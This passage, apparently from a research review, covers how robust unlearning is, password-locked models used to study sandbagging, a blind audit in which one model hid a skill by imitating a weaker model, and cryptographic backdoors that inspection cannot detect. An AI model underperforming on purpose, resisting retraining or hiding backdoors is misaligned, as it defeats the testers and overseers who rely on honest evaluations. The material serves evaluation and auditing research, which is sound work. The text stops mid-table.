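robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. A robustness score of 0 means no improvement on ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model resists relearning as well as the oracle. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, robustness didn't improve much until α reached about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to train an oracle.

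That saving applies only if the original model already exists. If a developer knows in advance what to exclude, training on filtered data takes one run, whereas training the full model and then applying UNDO takes the compute of 1.6 to 1.8 runs. UNDO makes more sense for a developer who also wants to keep the full model, or who can't label the pretraining data well enough to filter it.

The results on a real pretrained model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO (α = 0.25, β = 0) to Gemma-2-2B and attacked it in seven ways. UNDO consistently slowed relearning on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. This is plausible, but testing it would require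 a longer repair. Damage alone is also not enough, because a developer still has to restore the wanted abilities and then check by relearning that the unwanted one has not come back with them.

### How far the weights have moved

UNDO works by moving the weights far from their original values. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, examined whether distance from the original weights predicts resistance to relearning. They used image classifiers, which are small enough that the researchers could train the exact oracle for every case.

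In the main experiment, a network learned to sort the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and the researchers then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because an oracle labels a typical aeroplane correctly without having seen that picture, so forgetting it makes no visible difference. The oracle labelled fewer than half of the unusual pictures correctly.

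Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, near the oracle's level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on the retain set alone, which contains none of those pictures. The oracle's accuracy on the forgotten pictures hardly changed, but for some methods, including SCRUB and random relabelling, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Re-teaching cannot explain the rise, because the same data hardly helped the oracle. The influence of the forgotten pictures had remained in the weights, in a state the paper calls dormant.

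The researchers used two measures of separation. One is the ordinary distance between the original and unlearned weights,

distance = √( Σ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

where θᵢ and θ′ᵢ are the same weight before and after unlearning. The other is a test of the path between the two networks. It mixes their weights in varying proportions and measures the accuracy of each mixture. Between the original network and the oracle, accuracy collapsed partway along the path. Between the original and the SCRUB network it did not, which suggests that SCRUB had barely left the original's neighbourhood. The methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better, and distance was the more reliable of the two measures.

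Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds a little random noise to every weight, then repairs the network on the retain set. Another rewards the network during training for moving away from the original. Both resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. TAR added no resistance in these tests. The networks that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images.

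A small distance from the original model's weights is a useful warning sign, but a large one proves little. Reordering a network's neurons, along with their connections, changes many individual weights but leaves every output the same. The measure worked here because none of the methods was designed to inflate it. Like activation patching, it requires the original model.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

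A developer can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by filtering the unwanted text out of the pretraining data. The resulting model is an approximate oracle, limited by how much the filter misses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist drawn from hazardous-biology papers, which were about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strictest version removed all of them. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

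O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times longer than models protected by the best post-pretraining methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their biology scores either, although it quickly undid the protection from one of the post-pretraining methods. The filtered models showed no loss of general ability in any of the tests.

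They also cast some doubt on the standard biology test, WMDP-Bio, by finding that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it. They therefore used two stricter versions. One drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the alternatives. An attack that altered the filtered models' internal activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version but not on the other, and they suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. In the Zephyr results, the RMU version recovered to 62.4%, well above the 46% that the longest-answer trick scores. The NPO version recovered to only 47.4%, although there is no evidence that it used the trick.

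The resistance also has a practical limit. The attack used text equal to about 0.06% of the models' pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 10,000 steps could run more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

A model that never learned the material can also use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, blocked this kind of help, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. If the information is easy to find, a person could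 have looked it up without the model, so the extra danger may be small. When a model has a search tool, though, its capabilities depend on more than what its weights contain.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests don't depend on any particular fact. A model that never saw a set of facts is a meaningful baseline, but if they are right, there may be no clean equivalent for a general tendency.

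Filters can also work on smaller units than documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and removed individual medical tokens, leaving the rest of each document. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in, because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. To measure the effect they used a ratio of compute:

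slowdown = compute spent on filtered data ÷ compute that unfiltered training needs for the same medical loss

With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filtering. The largest models also scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on tests of other subjects. In a separate fine-tuning attack, filtering was ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

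### Confining the material to weights that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes, and a model may learn unwanted material from just a few missed documents. Other methods let the model see this material but control which weights learn from it, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called selective gradient masking.

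They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Training then treated the articles differently according to their labels:

- An article labelled as biology could change only the set-aside weights.
- A sample of articles labelled as something else ran with the set-aside weights switched off, so the rest of the model had to manage without them.
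- The remaining articles, 90% of the non-biology text, trained the whole model as usual.

At the end, the researchers zeroed the set-aside weights. They then fine-tuned this model and several comparison models on a mixture that was half biology, and measured how much training each needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything. The weak filter had removed only biology articles, while the strict filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The last column compares each model with the strictly filtered one, using the ratio defined above.

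| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU after normal pretraining | 50 | 13 million | 7.0 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 1.1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1.0 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1.0 |

Neither filtered model is a true oracle, because the weak filter leaves in biology that appears in articles on other subjects, and the strict filter removes related knowledge that would help any model learn biology. The true oracle's figure is probably close to theirs, and RMU's 50 steps are far below it. Some of the masked model's resistance may also come from general weakness, since it did slightly worse on other subjects, a loss the researchers estimate at 5% to 6% of training compute.

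Masking tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted material, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the weights set aside for Spanish, it was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. The unlabelled text had mostly changed the weights that were deleted. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

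Selective gradient masking has to start with pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to do something similar in a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. REX copies the experts that are used more for hazardous text than for general text and adds the copies to the model as new experts. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while the router learns to separate the two kinds of text. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

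On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed MMLU by less than three points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. An RMU version of the same model rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

That comparison is uneven. In the REX procedure, the developer restores the new experts for the fine-tuning and deletes them again before release, so they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that the training revives. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can continue to train a model without undoing the removal, but much weaker evidence that the removal would withstand an outsider trying to recover the knowledge. There is also no oracle for a model of this kind, so it is unclear how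 much of the ten-point rise is recovery.

### From small models to frontier systems

The oracle-matching result is the most likely to carry over to larger models, because it refutes the general assumption that matching outputs imply matching weights. One clear counterexample is enough to do that, whatever the model's size. The result is much weaker evidence of how large the hidden difference would be in a frontier model. A skill that took up half of a small model's training is a poor guide to how strongly a very large model learns from a few thousand scattered documents.

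The results on remedies are harder to extrapolate. Shilov and colleagues call theirs a proof of concept because their models were orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems and too weak to evaluate on WMDP, which left loss on biology text as the only measure. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were larger but deliberately undertrained. Training stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, a score nearly reachable by always picking the longest answer, and none of the models had the instruction training that makes a model useful in conversation. O'Brien and colleagues also note that their attacks set only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could extract.

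As models got larger, filtering became more effective and leakage from masking fell, which is encouraging. But the filtering results cover models of at most 1.8 billion weights, and the masking results at most 64 million. Both trends could weaken at larger sizes. Larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn more from a document that a filter misses. They are also better at reasoning from the material that remains and at using what a search tool returns.

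Cost will probably determine how many of these methods developers adopt. In the language models that approached an oracle's resistance, developers had either controlled what the weights learned from the start or rebuilt a large part of the network afterwards. This may be because the same weights serve many abilities, so removing one means reorganising much of what supports the others. There may be no cheap method that removes knowledge from a finished model and survives a deliberate attack. Distillation is the most practical route for now, because many developers already distil their models to save money and would only need to add an unlearning step beforehand.

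Testers of frontier models usually lack a baseline model that never learned the material, because hardly anyone will train a second frontier model just for comparison. They can still treat fast recovery after training on text that contains none of the answers as evidence that the original model kept the capability, but slow recovery is ambiguous.

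## Models trained to hide a skill, and audits that tried to find it

A tester who has only a suppressed model cannot be sure how much ability it still has. Researchers can get around this by hiding a skill themselves and keeping a way to restore it, so they know what a good test should find. They do this to study sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test. Developers have no reason to conceal refusal training and unlearning from testers, since these are safety measures, but sandbagging makes testers underrate the model. A company might want that to get a dangerous model through a safety evaluation, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions, and one side in a conflict might want to look weaker than it is.

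### Locking a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the kind of model that most of this research uses. They fine-tune a capable model on two sets of examples at once:

training data = { (x, weak answer to x) } ∪ { (password + x + password, strong answer to x) }

For each question x, the weak answer comes from a much less capable model and the strong answer from a good one. The finished model imitates the weak model unless the password appears in the prompt. Anyone with the password can measure the full skill, while a tester without it sees only the weak performance.

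Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, a request to translate French words is reasonable unless the prompt includes a French dictionary. A password-locked skill meets this definition because the password brings it out, but unlearned knowledge that returns only after fine-tuning does not.

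The researchers locked models on programming, competition mathematics, MMLU questions and critiquing faulty code. For programming, they trained a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights to imitate a Pythia model with one billion. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden skills without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

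Weak demonstrations often recovered only part of the hidden skill. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they got. This is a problem for evaluations of very capable models, because people may be unable to write demonstrations that match the models' hidden abilities.

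A tester who cannot produce good answers may still be able to recognise them, so the researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and trains on its own successes. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code criticism. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a Pythia model that was very bad at it and so had hardly any successes to train on.

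Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. But fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the others.

The changes made by fine-tuning can be easy to undo, so Greenblatt and colleagues also tried building the lock in from the start of training. They trained small networks of 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the task before the lock, and others learned both together. Unlocking the networks that learned both together took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

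Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues extended this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by comparing ways of unlocking such models. They also made the models harder to unlock by adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing, to the password lock. According to a summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, but activation steering (pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction) failed, and only fine-tuning worked for programming. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

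### A blind audit of five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something, but an auditor of a real model does not know whether there is anything to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditors under the same uncertainty in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute with collaborators from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

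A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, meaning they underperformed unless a password was present, and the other three were harmless. To win, a blue team of similar size had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each harmless one. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weak model it knew was not sandbagging, but not with the other four.

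In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune them. It did not learn its score between the phases. The table gives the team's overall probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Without training | With training |
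|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests by imitating Llama-3.1-8B | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on cybersecurity challenges | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched language while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Harmless copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that do nothing | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

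The blue team classified one model of five correctly without training and two with it. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning, but that explains only part of its errors. After the first phase, the team said it was confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict without training was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak on a set of reasoning tests where Oak was not sandbagging.

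Cedar escaped detection because the red team had trained it to match the full output probabilities of a real weaker model, so it made the kind of mistakes a genuinely weak model makes. In an earlier practice game, the red team had trained a model on answers produced under an instruction to underperform. That model sometimes made obviously deliberate errors, and the blue team caught it by reading the transcripts.

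The harmless models showed apparent signs of sandbagging. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% on GPQA as suspiciously close to a half. Yew was the same as the honest comparison model and performed at its level, but the blue team had expected the suspects to be more capable and took the weakness as a sign of sandbagging. Linear probes trained to recognise deception did give raised scores for Cedar on many tests, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

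### One demonstration, and the false alarms

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned the models on a single transcript of a Claude model solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, by amounts that matched how much it had been hiding, and ended higher than its scores with the password. The blue team then confidently identified it.

Oak should have been as easy to catch. It sandbagged only on challenges in which a model uses software tools to break into a system, and only when the list of tools had the usual four-space indentation (a two-space indentation was the password). The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on those challenges. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement, and became less suspicious of it. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration of the challenges, and its score on them rose by about 35 percentage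 points. A single demonstration therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but the researchers already knew what Oak was hiding when they tried it.

The password raised Oak's score by 13 points. If those 13 points are what Oak was hiding, then about 22 of the 35 points it gained in training were ordinary improvement. As in the test of gpt-oss, the training both revealed ability and added to it.

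Training on one demonstration also improved some honest models. It raised Baobab's GPQA score by 10 points, so the blue team kept believing that Baobab was sandbagging on that test. It also raised the honest comparison model's score on some of the reasoning tests by 10 points. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

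These false alarms show why sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect. The gain from training on the test task mixes hidden skill with ordinary improvement. To remove sandbagging, a tester only needs the gain to be at least as large as the hidden skill. Ordinary improvement does no harm, and may even bring the measurement closer to the model's true best. Detecting sandbagging means working out whether any of the gain was hidden skill, which is difficult because ordinary improvement varies with the model and the task. A threshold of 15 points would have separated Oak on its challenges from Baobab on GPQA, but honest models that had seen a winning game of tic-tac-toe would have easily exceeded it. To measure ordinary improvement, an auditor would need an honest version of the same model, which auditors don't have.

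Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train models on the test task, even when they don't suspect anything. This is sensible advice for estimating what a model can do, but it doesn't show a regulator whether someone tried to deceive the testers. The researchers agree that this still requires better detection.

Training on other tasks was a poor substitute for training on the hidden one. It worked on Cedar, where one GPQA demonstration raised the score on the cybersecurity challenges by 17 points and on tic-tac-toe by 41, but it made almost no difference for Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that gains from demonstrations in one subject spread to others when the lock covered them all, while training on an unlocked subject did little. A developer can therefore hide one narrow skill from testers who train the model on everything else. Improvement across tasks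 also didn't prove that a model was hiding skills, since a programming demonstration raised the reasoning score of the comparison model, which was not hiding any, by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did.

The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. This raised no scores and lowered many, so a skill hidden this way is separate from the refusals that the training removes.

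Taylor and colleagues ran a small study, with one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game. They made both sandbagging models in the final from the same Llama model, and they say they cannot estimate how often an audit would succeed. Their study better supports the claim that a careful attempt to hide sandbagging can defeat experienced testers, since one case is enough to show that.

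### Opening the lock without retraining

In 2026, several groups tried to restore hidden skills by editing a model's activations while it runs, leaving the weights alone. Le and colleagues record the activations h with and without the password on about 40 questions and find the direction v along which the averages differ. They then run the locked model and apply

h → h − (h · v) v + t v

The second term removes the model's current position along v, and the third replaces it with t, the average position when the model answers honestly. An automated search selects the five or so layers where they do this.

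A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights illustrates why simpler steering had failed. Its locked position along v was −28 and its honest position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 61% of the way, to roughly −28 + 0.61 × 96 ≈ 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, a common way of switching off a direction, covers only 29% of the distance, so it usually left this model locked. Other edits that move the position too little fail in the same way.

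Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, mostly on multiple-choice science questions. Their edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the weights, a method proposed earlier, recovered at most 3%. On three password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the edit recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. It also recovered over 90% of the hidden programming skill in three specialist coding models, but only 39% in a general-purpose model.

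The edit nearly matches fine-tuning, but it needs examples of the model behaving honestly, which the researchers got in these experiments by using the password. Fine-tuning needs a correct demonstration and no password. Examples recorded on harmless school science restored about 90% of hidden hazardous-biology performance, but recovery fell to about 28% without any use of the password. A direction found in a model that had only been told to underperform also failed on a model with a trained lock. Fine-tuning is still the more practical method for an auditor who does not know how a model hides its skill.

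*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), by the same three researchers, explains where such an edit works. They propose that early layers write a signal to underperform into the activations, and a later layer reads the signal and settles on an answer. Editing a single layer works if the edit comes after the signal is last written and before the answer is settled. Such edits succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%, on models whose sandbagging was prompted, fine-tuned or learned through reinforcement learning.

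Both studies found that the edits fail on circuit-broken models. When the password is absent, every layer in a middle band of these models pushes the activations away from their normal values, so later layers undo a correction made at any one point. The single-layer edit failed in all 15 runs. In Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, the multi-layer edit recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although accuracy with the password was close to the original. On a model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the edit recovered 35% when only coherent answers were counted. Recovery was 89% when measured only by the probabilities of the answer letters, but the model's text was mostly incoherent.

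Tan and colleagues did unlock the circuit-broken models another way. They stored the internal record that a password leaves in a model's attention layers and inserted it while the model answered questions without the password. Recovery was complete, as expected from their proof that this procedure gives the same answers as typing the password into the prompt. Surprisingly, a wrong password worked equally well if it had the same format, a word and a number between vertical bars. Without the bars, recovery was 60% to 70%. Their proof implies that typing a wrong password in the right format would also have unlocked the models. These models respond to anything that looks like a password, so a developer who wanted to keep testers out would train the model to ignore wrong passwords that resemble the real one.

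In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. They measured how the activity of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between words, varies together. They then switched off the heads whose links to their group weakened most during sandbagging. This partly restored performance in models that had been told to underperform, but on password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models it improved on ordinary prompting by at most about 1.4 points. Their strongest variant is a form of retraining, because it trains a few parameters for each selected head while leaving most of the model frozen. The table shows accuracy on the Mistral models.

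| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Opening of the answer supplied | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| A few parameters in selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning recovered little from the models with plain password locks in the study by Niyigaba and colleagues, although it worked on every such model in the study by Le and colleagues. One possible reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, while the released models hide hazardous knowledge. Their results on circuit-broken models also differ greatly between two versions of the same model. As with unlearned knowledge, a fine-tuning attempt may fail only because of the training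 data and settings chosen.

### Locks that nobody tried to make strong

The main limit of this evidence is that skills hidden by researchers may be easier to recover than skills hidden by methods designed to resist recovery. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, while real underperformance could depend on context in much more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to resist jailbreaks, and they did not study the case where a developer also uses techniques to make fine-tuning fail. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training models against probes and other internal detectors. Circuit breaking was designed to stop harmful answers rather than to deceive auditors, but it shows how much difference one added protection can make. A model could also resist retraining of its own accord, which these experiments did not test.

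### The cryptographic worst case

Cryptography offers a way to ask how good a lock could be in principle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a client pays a company to train a classifier, a model that answers yes or no. The dishonest company returns one with a backdoor. With a secret key, it can change any input very slightly and reverse the answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.)

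The first construction works on any classifier. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and reverses the answer if it is. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Neither a tester who can only submit inputs nor someone who holds the weights can feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. This protection is far stronger than that of the passwords above, where a wrong guess in the right format was enough. But the construction doesn't hide the checking component, so an inspector might notice it.

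Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a company can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of training. Fine-tuning such a network would not recover a hidden skill. Its resistance to training would be conspicuous, though, since an ordinary network changes during training.

The second construction hides the backdoor from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network:

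answer = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π( gᵢ · x + bᵢ ) ) )

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but it draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution, so that every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half for some secret key k. Adding k to the input shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the answer. To detect this, an inspector would have to tell the doctored gᵢ from ordinary random numbers. Doing so is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve and use as a basis for encryption. Anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

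In Deeb and Roger's terms, the weights carry information about the backdoor, because an inspector with unlimited computing power could find it. But the guarantee is that no efficient test can extract that information, including one that retrains the network and observes the result.

The second proof covers networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, using either cosine or one other activation function, whereas training a language model changes every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden from an inspector with the weights could also survive further training. Their backdoor reverses a yes-or-no answer. Hiding a large skill, such as expertise in virology, would require concealing a lot of knowledge and the machinery for using it, and the theorem does not show that this is possible. It does rule out a general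 guarantee that access to the weights is enough to find hidden behaviour.

Because a backdoor can be infeasible to detect, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to neutralise one without finding it. The company could prove that it ran the agreed training on properly generated random numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training, and the client must already know which algorithm to ask for. Alternatively, the client could add random noise to each input and average the answers, which smooths out the effect of small secret changes to the input. This works only if the client knows roughly how large those changes can be, and a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

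## Why rivals misreport their strength, and what makes a signal honest

A company that hides a model's skill from a regulator usually wants permission to release it. Rivals who might fight over something have other reasons to misstate what they can do, which political scientists have studied in states. War destroys lives and money, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever the war would decide, yet wars happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational leaders from finding such an agreement.

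### The settlement that both sides should prefer

Fearon imagines two people bargaining over $100. If they cannot agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than a fight.

In general, let the prize be worth 1, let p be the probability that side A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting to A and B. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share of a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to fighting whenever

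p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide, the amount that fighting would waste. The result requires that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize or make up the difference with money or other concessions. Fearon thinks these conditions usually hold, though he allows that Hitler may have liked to gamble.

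The range can seem to disappear if both sides are too confident. If each person in the example is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. But rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the disagreement must come from private information, which one side has and the other lacks. The two sides could resolve the disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that they often don't because each also wants a good deal, and telling the truth may get it a worse one.

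### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. B may be weak or strong, and only B knows which. A makes a single offer, and if B refuses, they fight.

| | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value of fighting to B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of fighting to A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Shares for B that both prefer to fighting | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

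The two ranges in the last row do not overlap, so no single offer suits both cases. A's sensible choices are to offer 0.2, which only a weak B accepts, or 0.5, which B accepts either way. If A thinks B is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.8 − 0.5q

to A, while the high offer is worth 0.5 for certain. The low offer is better whenever q is below 0.6. A then ends up fighting every strong B, which happens with probability q. At q = 0.3, for example, the low offer is worth 0.65, so A rationally accepts a 30% chance of a conflict that both sides would have avoided if A had known B's strength.

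The same offer made with the same beliefs sometimes leads to peace and sometimes to a fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, generalizes this point. It argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin landed heads.

Besides private information, Fearon's other main obstacle to a settlement is a commitment problem, in which the sides know everything about each other but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose attacking first improves a side's chances. With costs of 0.1 each, no peaceful split is stable if A's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when A attacks first than when B does, because at least one side would gain by attacking whatever the split. Better information about strength would not help in that case.

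### Why the weak boast and the strong hide

If A believed whatever B announced, a weak B could claim to be strong and receive 0.5 instead of 0.2. A should therefore ignore the announcement. Fearon proves a version of this for his own model. If making a statement doesn't itself change either side's payoff, the statement leaves the demand and the risk of war unchanged, unless the side making demands chooses among them at random.

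He finds the same thing in the crisis that led to the First World War. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders knew that Russia would have given it even if it had been bluffing.

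A strong B has the opposite temptation if surprise is worth something. Suppose that A takes B for weak, offers 0.2 and does not prepare for a serious fight, and that this adds s to B's chance of winning. By refusing and fighting, a strong B gets

0.6 + s − 0.1 = 0.5 + s

If B had revealed its strength, A would have offered 0.5, so B gains by looking weak if surprise adds anything. This depends partly on A's bargaining power, which lets A offer a B it knows is strong no more than B would get by fighting. If they split the gains from peace evenly, a strong B could get 0.6 by revealing its strength, and hiding it would help only if s were above 0.1.

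Japan faced both problems before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. Fearon argues that it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and revealing Japan's plan for winning would have made it less likely to work.

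### Feigning weakness

In late 1950, American commanders in Korea had to judge whether China would enter the war. China had made threats but taken few visible steps to back them up, and the Americans concluded it was not serious. They estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" had crossed into North Korea, but the real number was over 300,000. The troops had marched in secret, with orders to stand still if aircraft appeared, and their counter-attack shattered the American-led offensive.

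Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China did not show its strength, when a visible army might have deterred the Americans. He answers that showing it would also have let them prepare. In his model, the side with the secret makes a demand, and the other side accepts or fights. If the other side chooses to fight, it can first pay to arm itself.

The earlier example can be extended to show how this works. B now makes the demand, and arming costs A 0.15.

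| | B's chance of winning if A has not armed | B's chance if A has armed |
|---|---|---|
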